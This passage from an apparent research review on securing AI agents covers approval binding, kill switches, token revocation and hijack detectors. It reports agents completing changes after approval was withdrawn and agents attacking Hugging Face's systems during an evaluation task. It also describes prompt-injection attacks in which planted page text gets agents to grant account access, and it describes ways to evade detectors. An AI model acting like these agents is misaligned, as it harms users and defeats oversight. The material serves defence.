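Santos-Grueiro first measured what agents do without this protection. Five models worked on 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During the task, the test software withdrew the approval or altered a condition. The table shows in how many runs the agent finished the task by making a change that was no longer authorised.

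| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests. The first column partly reflects changes that the agents could not have discovered. But even when an agent could have found the change by reading the available data, every model went ahead more than half the time. Telling the agent about the change helped a great deal, although a notice can't help if the approval is withdrawn after the agent last checks.

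With commit-time checks, none of the models made an unauthorised change, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The more informative result is that the service refused no legitimate changes when nothing had been withdrawn.

A second test used OpenHands to fix real bugs and publish the result. In 12 runs, somebody had withdrawn the approval, but the service checked only that the code repository was unchanged. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12. The published code passed its tests, so a company that measured only whether the work was done would have missed the withdrawn approval. With the full check, the service blocked live publication in all 12 matching runs. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a separately approved staging system, as its instructions allowed.

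These were small tests with simulated or specially written approval policies, and the withdrawals came from the test software, not an attacker. The method also depends on someone closing every route around the service and listing every fact that matters, because the check can't protect a fact that the policy omits.

### What the check costs

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler check that enforced the same policy. Users would not notice the added delay because a model takes seconds to respond.

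Workers have to repeat more work when they compete for the same resource. When 16 workers held reservations for one target, only one could finish. Its change made the version named in the other 15 reservations out of date, so those workers had to start again. When the workers had different targets and ten-second reservations, all of them finished. With reservations of a tenth of a second, about 96% finished on cloud machines, but almost none did on a desktop where one program handled all 16 workers. Longer reservations avoid those failures but let a withdrawn approval remain usable for longer.

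Tying an approval to too many facts also blocks legitimate work. In a LangChain test, all five models proposed two changes to the same ticket at once, and the reviewer approved both. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, so the service refused the second. In another test, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval only to the facts relevant to its change, which let through all nine harmless requests that a version counter for the whole service had blocked.

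### Microsoft's protocol and KedgeFlow

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds policy enforcement, identity and isolation to agents (Microsoft, 2026). On 13 September the project accepted ADR 0030, which records its decision to use an approval protocol that binds each approval to an action and refuses by default. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines "accepted" as implemented. Because each approval is bound to an action, a changed action has no matching approval. Santos-Grueiro says the protocol checks a one-time approval and marks it as used in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same one. He reports no test of the protocol.

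*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar design in more detail and tests part of it. An agent receives a signed permission that names the user, the program, the action, its parameters, the target and the expiry time. The agent presents this permission to a gateway, which alone holds the credentials for the target system. The gateway compares the request with the permission, marks the permission as used, obtains a credential, checks that the policy still allows the action, and then sends the request.

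In He and Yu's example, an agent has approval to take a test machine out of service but instead names a machine that runs the production database. KedgeFlow rejects the request because the target is different. It checks the target before marking the approval as used, so a hijacker can't use up somebody's approval by sending altered requests.

To test simultaneous reuse, He and Yu sent 32 calls with the same permission at once. One succeeded and the gateway refused the other 31. In a larger test of the shared record alone, programs made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 permissions and claimed each one exactly once. If the target's reply is lost, KedgeFlow keeps the permission marked as used and, like Agent libOS, records the outcome as unknown.

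Both designs handle changed parameters and simultaneous reuse in much the same way. The published evidence for KedgeFlow is better but still limited, because He and Yu used a mock target and ran everything on one computer. KedgeFlow can't recognise when two separately issued permissions are for the same transaction, so if a hijacker gets the company to approve the same invoice twice, the gateway will allow two payments.

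### When the agent presses the approval button

A web service may ask a signed-in user to approve another program's access to their account. An agent operating the browser can click the approve button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested how easily text on a page could get an agent to do this, and whether the service could prevent it.

He ran the experiments in June 2026 using an open-source browser agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on a local test server that treated the agent as signed in. The user asked only for a summary of a page in one scenario, and asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in the other. An attacker's note on the page presented an extra action as part of the work. The action was either to grant another program access to the account or to register a webhook, an address where the service would send the account's billing events.

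Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, granting access in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. It attempted neither action in any of the 92 runs where the page had a harmless note instead.

The defence was a gate on the server. Before the agent started, the server received a list of what the user's task had authorised, either a named program and account or a named webhook address. It then refused any request that wasn't on the list. In 70 attack runs with the gate, the agent made an unauthorised request every time, often more than once, and the gate rejected all 103.

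The user had authorised nothing in the attack tasks, so a working gate had to reject everything. The result still shows that the protection came from the gate, not from a more cautious agent. An instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 stating the same policy gave much weaker protection, and 7 of 10 access attacks still succeeded.

The gate also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it. In a harder test, the user named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and did not try to approve the wrong account.

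The gate blocks some legitimate actions when the user's request is vague. If the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup a guide lists, the gate blocks the webhook registration even when the address is genuine, and the user has to repeat the request with the address included. Hossen did not measure how often this would happen. His program for reading tasks recognised only two forms of request, both written for the experiment. A program that interpreted ordinary requests would make mistakes, blocking some actions the user wanted and allowing others they didn't.

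The service also needs a way to identify sessions controlled by an agent, and it must receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications can arrange both, but an outside service would need a standard way to receive the list.

### Narrow approvals, tired users and waiting agents

Requiring an exact approval for every action would bring back the constant prompts that standing approvals were meant to avoid. If an agent runs a project's tests 40 times in an afternoon and each prompt takes the developer 15 seconds, she spends ten minutes on them. If she is in a meeting when a prompt appears, the agent has to wait until she gets back. She may also stop reading the prompts, as can happen with frequent login requests.

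None of these experiments had people answering prompts during their work, so they don't show how many exact approvals a user will read carefully. A company has to decide which actions justify an interruption. Running tests in a container without credentials or a network connection can have a standing approval, because a hijacker gains little from that approval. Paying someone, publishing a release, granting access and changing the approval rules themselves should each need an exact approval that works once. Least privilege also reduces the number of prompts, because actions the session has no permission to take don't need one.

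Standing approvals can also be compatible with binding. Santos-Grueiro's scheme allows a rule such as "Allow Always" if the approval service records exactly what the rule covers and issues separate evidence for each action under it. The developer approves the rule once, but the service checks every action against the recorded limits and can stop issuing evidence when she withdraws the rule. A hijacker can still do anything within those limits, so the rule has to be narrow.

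Similar actions can be grouped so that a person approves them together. The finance manager could see five invoices on one screen, with the payee and amount for each, and confirm them all at once. The approval service would then create five single-use approvals. This interrupts the manager once instead of five times, and a hijacker can't add a sixth payment or redirect one of the five. But a false invoice that was already on the list is easier to miss when the list is long.

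### When the user approves a harmful action

Binding ensures that the action carried out is the one the user approved, so it does not protect a user who approves a harmful action that the screen shows correctly. If an agent proposes a hostile package, as in Tenet's attack, and the developer approves it under its real name, the harness installs that package. Kumar does not count such cases as hijacked approvals, because the product did what the person agreed to. He and Yu showed the same limit by giving KedgeFlow a deliberately permissive policy, under which it correctly authorised and carried out a harmful change.

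A hijacked agent can also help persuade the user to approve a request. In 49 of the 53 access attacks that Hossen's gate stopped, the agent's final report told the user to approve the access request as a next step. If the user followed that advice, the approval would genuinely come from the user. Hossen therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly instead of through the agent's summary.

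The approval prompt could also show where the proposal came from. A user can judge "Install this package" more easily if the prompt notes that the package name appeared only in an error report from a stranger. For large payments or changes to who has access, a company can require approval from a second person who hasn't been reading the agent's explanations. That person should decide on a separate device that someone controlling the user's browser can't reach.

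## How can a hijacked session be stopped?

If a hijacker gets past the approval rules, the company has to stop the agent and revoke all the authority the session has granted. Closing the program only stops the agent, so a kill switch has to reach the services that accept the agent's requests as well as the machine the agent runs on.

### What keeps working after the process ends

Suppose an intruder has taken over the developer's bug-fixing agent through a planted ticket. Within 20 minutes, the agent has sent the intruder a copy of its repository token, started a subagent on a rented machine, requested an export of the customer list from a reporting service, and scheduled a nightly job. The developer notices something odd and closes the terminal.

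The harness stops, but the intruder still has the token and the subagent is still working. The export is still in the reporting service's queue, and the nightly job will start at 02:00. The saved conversation contains the planted instructions, so the agent may follow them again when the user resumes the session.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the process exit. A remote worker still acts on a message from the agent, because a queue had already accepted it.

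A small test without real outside services reproduced the problem. An action the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only withdrew the agent's authority at its source. In two other runs, the receiving service had also been instructed to refuse anything based on the old authority, and it rejected the action. A few scripted runs can't show how often this happens, but they show that a company has to stop late actions at the service that would carry them out.

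Cancelling a run is often only a request for it to stop. Zhu and Wang note that neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that all the work behind a task has stopped when a client asks to cancel it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, also found that in six agent frameworks, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether it did depended on details that the person cancelling the run can't see. In LangGraph, a tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the cancellation, but the same tool stopped cleanly when it ran in a form that Python could interrupt.

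An approval prompt can't replace a stop button either. In five of the frameworks, if the agent started two actions in the same step and one needed approval, the other went ahead without waiting. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, and all 577 actions that ran alongside one awaiting approval took effect before anyone had decided whether to approve it.

His solution is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It blocked every failure he had measured, provided the agent had no route around it, and added about a millisecond to each write.

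### The shutdown, in order

A company can stop the developer's session in six steps.

1. Block outgoing actions. The company cuts the session's network access and has its gateways refuse the session's requests. Finding every process and token takes time, and the agent could keep sending out data while people look for them.
2. Halt the session and its children. The company pauses the harness, the subagent and any background programs, then removes the queued export and the nightly job. If it halted only the harness, the subagent could finish the intruder's work. Pausing a process before ending it also preserves its memory for investigators.
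3. Revoke credentials and approvals. The refresh tokens and saved logins go first, because they can produce new access tokens. The access tokens, API keys, standing approvals and unused single-use approvals follow. With the harness already halted, it can't request replacements.
4. Quarantine checkpoints. The company blocks the use of every checkpoint, memory note and settings file that the hijacker could have influenced. Otherwise an automatic restart might load the planted instructions again.
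5. Preserve logs. Investigators copy the logs and the paused memory to storage that the session could never write to, before anyone cleans or rebuilds the machine.
6. Restart only from verified state, with a new login and new credentials.

Zhu and Wang use a different order. Their protocol first stops new authority from being issued, then has each service refuse the old authority, and then accounts for whatever remains. Their order is better if the intruder has already copied a token, because blocking the agent's network doesn't stop the intruder from using the token on another computer. This happened in the Drift thefts, where the thief didn't need the agent. A company with enough people should block and revoke at the same time.

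A company under pressure can easily skip checking what happened to requests made before the shutdown. Zhu and Wang's protocol declares the shutdown complete only when every registered service has confirmed that it refuses the old authority and has accounted for those earlier requests. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the company waits. In the developer's case, if the reporting service can't confirm whether the export ran, the company should assume that the intruder has the customer list.

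The second step is harder when a subagent also works for a colleague. Halting it interrupts legitimate work, but leaving it running may let it continue the intruder's job with the colleague's permissions. Zhu and Wang would let the subagent continue once it had explicitly switched to the colleague's authority and dropped everything that relied on the developer's. That solves the authority problem but doesn't remove hostile text from the subagent's context, so after a hijacking it's safer to start a fresh subagent for the colleague.

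To restart the session, the company needs a signed checkpoint saved before the agent read the ticket, so it must find out when that happened. If nobody can establish the time, the developer should start a new session from code that a person has reviewed, without the saved conversation. The harness must also take its list of used approvals from the outside record, not from the checkpoint.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. The company can delete a scheduled job and close a malicious code change, but it can't recall customer data that has reached the intruder.

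### One copied token, minute by minute

A stolen token can keep working even after a company completes the third step. Suppose the identity provider issues the agent's repository token at minute 0, valid for 60 minutes. The intruder copies it at minute 10. At minute 20, the company kills the agent and revokes the token.

Many services check tokens offline, verifying the identity provider's signature and the token's expiry time without contacting the provider. At minute 21 the signature is still valid and the token has 39 minutes left, so the service accepts the intruder's copy. The intruder has access for 50 minutes in total, 40 of them after the agent has stopped.

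Another service might check the token with the identity provider on every call. It refuses the intruder's first call after minute 20, so the copy is useful for only ten minutes. But this works only because somebody revoked the token. If the company had only killed the agent, the identity provider would have kept confirming the token as valid until minute 60.

| How the service checks the token | Copy works until, if the company only kills the agent | Copy works until, if it also revokes the token at minute 20 |
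|---|---|---|
| Offline | Minute 60 | Minute 60 |
| With the identity provider, on every call | Minute 60 | Minute 20 |
| With the identity provider, reusing each answer for five minutes | Minute 60 | Minute 25 at the latest |

Reusing cached access decisions for longer gives an intruder more time to act without a new check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a support agent that keeps relying on cached decisions after an intruder has compromised one of its components. The intruder can then use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The guidance recommends checking identity and authorisation centrally for each request.

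Companies that can't accept the delay of checking every call have two other options. Continuous access evaluation can notify a service of the revocation, provided that the service is set up to receive the message. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage even when services check tokens offline. If this token had lasted 15 minutes, the copy would have expired five minutes after the theft, although an intruder who had also copied the refresh token could have used it to get another.

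None of these checks stops work that a service has already accepted. If the intruder requests an export at minute 15, the service may finish it at minute 30 without checking the token again. The company has to cancel the export separately.

### A switch that doesn't depend on the agent

The simplest way to try to stop a hijacked agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. But this only adds text to a context that already contains the hijacker's instructions, which may include an order to ignore such messages or to claim that the work has ended. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, and that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it can't change, disable or get around.

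*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) compares an AI kill-switch to the emergency-stop button on industrial machinery, where the power to halt lies in the machine's surroundings. An agent's surroundings are the network, the services that issue its credentials, and the system that runs its processes. The kill-switch should act on all three from a separate account. If it ran under the developer's own account on her laptop, a hijacked agent might be able to edit the switch's settings or shut it down first.

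A switch can also stop an agent by default. Under Metere's short leases, an agent stops unless something outside keeps renewing its lease. This protects against an intruder who blocks the stop command, because blocking the connection also prevents the renewal. However, an ordinary network fault stops agents that haven't been hijacked.

The switch needs its own authentication because stopping an agent can be an attack. Cline's Kanban server let any website end a running task, and *The Law of Stop* warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. An attacker could stop agents to disrupt a company's work or to disable intrusion monitoring. Stopping a payment agent at the right moment may also cause a second payment, as in Action Replay.

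The agent session should therefore never hold the credential for the switch, which could be a passkey on a separate device. The credential should only be able to stop sessions. OpenClaw's gateway token showed the danger of one credential that can both control an agent and change its safeguards.

A company can let many employees stop an agent, since a mistaken stop just wastes some time. Restarting it should require stronger proof of identity and perhaps a second person's approval, because a mistaken restart may hand the agent back to the intruder. The company also needs a way to stop the agent when its usual login system is down, since an intruder may have caused the outage.

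### What can reveal a hijack

Somebody has to notice the hijacking before they can use the switch, and this is difficult because the hijacked agent has valid credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that audit logs appear legitimate when an intruder works through a trusted agent, which delays detection. Investigators have to look for actions that don't fit the agent's task.

In the developer's session, the agent is correcting delivery dates, so it has no reason to export customer records or schedule a nightly job. The order of its actions can also suggest a hijacking, such as reading a credential file and then contacting an unfamiliar address. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls. A gateway can record these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, so the detector doesn't rely on the agent's own account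 of its work.

The agent's account is still useful to compare with the logs. If the agent reports that it fixed the dates and ran the tests, but the gateway recorded an export, the mismatch is a strong warning. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, and advises companies to deny agents write access to those logs.

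In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor of this kind. A language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions, then judges whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. The researchers ran the monitor on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, once with an open model and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

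Both versions caught about nine in ten hijacked sessions, but one raised far more false alarms than the other. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

| Model behind the monitor | Hijacked sessions flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 18 | 170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 18 | 37 |

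With Llama, fewer than one alert in ten would be real, and with Sonnet about one in three. If fewer than one session in 50 is hijacked, an even larger share of alerts would be false. Published evaluations tend to obscure this problem because their test samples contain many more attacks. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

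Sonnet's advantage also disappeared on AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificially generated sessions. It flagged 31.3% of the sessions without a successful attack, compared with 22.1% for Llama. Some of those sessions were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A Llama model also generated all the sessions in the benchmark, which may have helped Llama. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agents' sessions before relying on a published figure.

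Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none distinguished hijacked sessions from ordinary ones better than chance. One of the same designs was almost perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of that benchmark's hijacked sessions and in no ordinary one, so the detector had largely learned stock attack phrases that a real attacker would not use.

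An attacker may be able to evade detectors without rewording the planted text, by making it longer. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in AgentDrift cut the share of attacked sessions that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, and reduced another detector's share from 68% to zero. The researchers did not check whether agents would still follow the longer text, so the result shows only how fragile the detectors were.

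Raising the alert threshold doesn't necessarily remove false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) reports 14 false alarms from another trained detector, and in 12 of them the detector put the probability of an attack above 99%. Most came from coding and web tasks. Some involved security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection, which are normal work for a coding agent but resemble what an intruder does after breaking in.

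With error rates like these, an alert should pause a session before destroying anything. The Singapore Consensus recommends slowing, pausing, isolating or ending an agent, depending on how serious the anomaly is. If a person needed five minutes to check each paused session, the 188 alerts from the Llama version would take almost 16 hours and the 55 from the Sonnet version less than five hours. The company can save revocation for confirmed cases and stronger evidence, such as the same token arriving from two computers.

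Abbasi and colleagues scored each session only after it had ended, so their results indicate how many hijackings an audit would find, but not how many a monitor could interrupt in time.

Even a well-equipped company can take days to connect an attack to its own agents. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received an internal alert about suspicious activity on 19 July and linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the compromise ended. The agents were pursuing an evaluation task and had not been hijacked.

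A company with a hijacked agent could face a similar delay. Nine days is 216 times the life of a one-hour token, so an intruder might finish long before anyone tried to stop the session. Fast revocation limits the damage after discovery, but during those nine days the only limits are those the company set beforehand.

### Official guidance, products and stopping times

Government guidance now recommends having a way to stop agents but doesn't specify how fast it should work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend live monitoring with the ability to interrupt a task, automatic limits on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to a known good version. They also tell organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A shorter July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026)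 repeats the advice to have a way to interrupt or halt agents.

In its technical standard for government agencies, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists kill-switches, rollback and secure decommissioning as ways to halt an agent rapidly and restore the last known safe state. The standard's introduction gives no figure for how fast this should happen. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* cites the EU AI Act as an example of how laws increasingly require a runtime kill-switch. The Act's human oversight requirement covers systems it classes as high-risk, so many coding agents probably fall outside it.

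Some products include parts of this design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated sandboxes, issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. Deleting the sandbox prevents the frozen agent from resuming. Copies of the old OpenShell credentials would stop working, but a separate API key that the agent had found on a developer's laptop presumably would not. The paper is a legal proposal and reports no test of the feature.

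The same paper proposes that revoking an agent's credentials should also invalidate every credential derived from them, including those of its subagents, whether or not the agent cooperates. That would have cut off the developer's subagent without anyone finding it first. This works only if every service can tell where a credential came from, which an ordinary API key doesn't show.

Almost no one has published how long it takes to stop a hijacked session. Khan measured whether actions took effect after a stop, but not how long a complete shutdown took. His one-millisecond figure is the delay his gate adds to normal work. The closest figure to a stopping time comes from Metere, whose agents and simulations took about eight seconds to pause, in a test that didn't include tokens copied to another machine.

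A company can measure how long it takes to stop a hijacked session by running a harmless test session. Before using the switch, the tester copies the session's token to a second computer, queues an action for a few minutes later, and starts a subagent. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests recording when the authority ends and when the activity stops, and measuring the interval between them. For a hijacked session, the second time should be when any service last accepted a request from the agent, its subagent, its queued work or the copied token. It is much easier to record when the process exited, but an intruder with a copy of the token can continue long after that.
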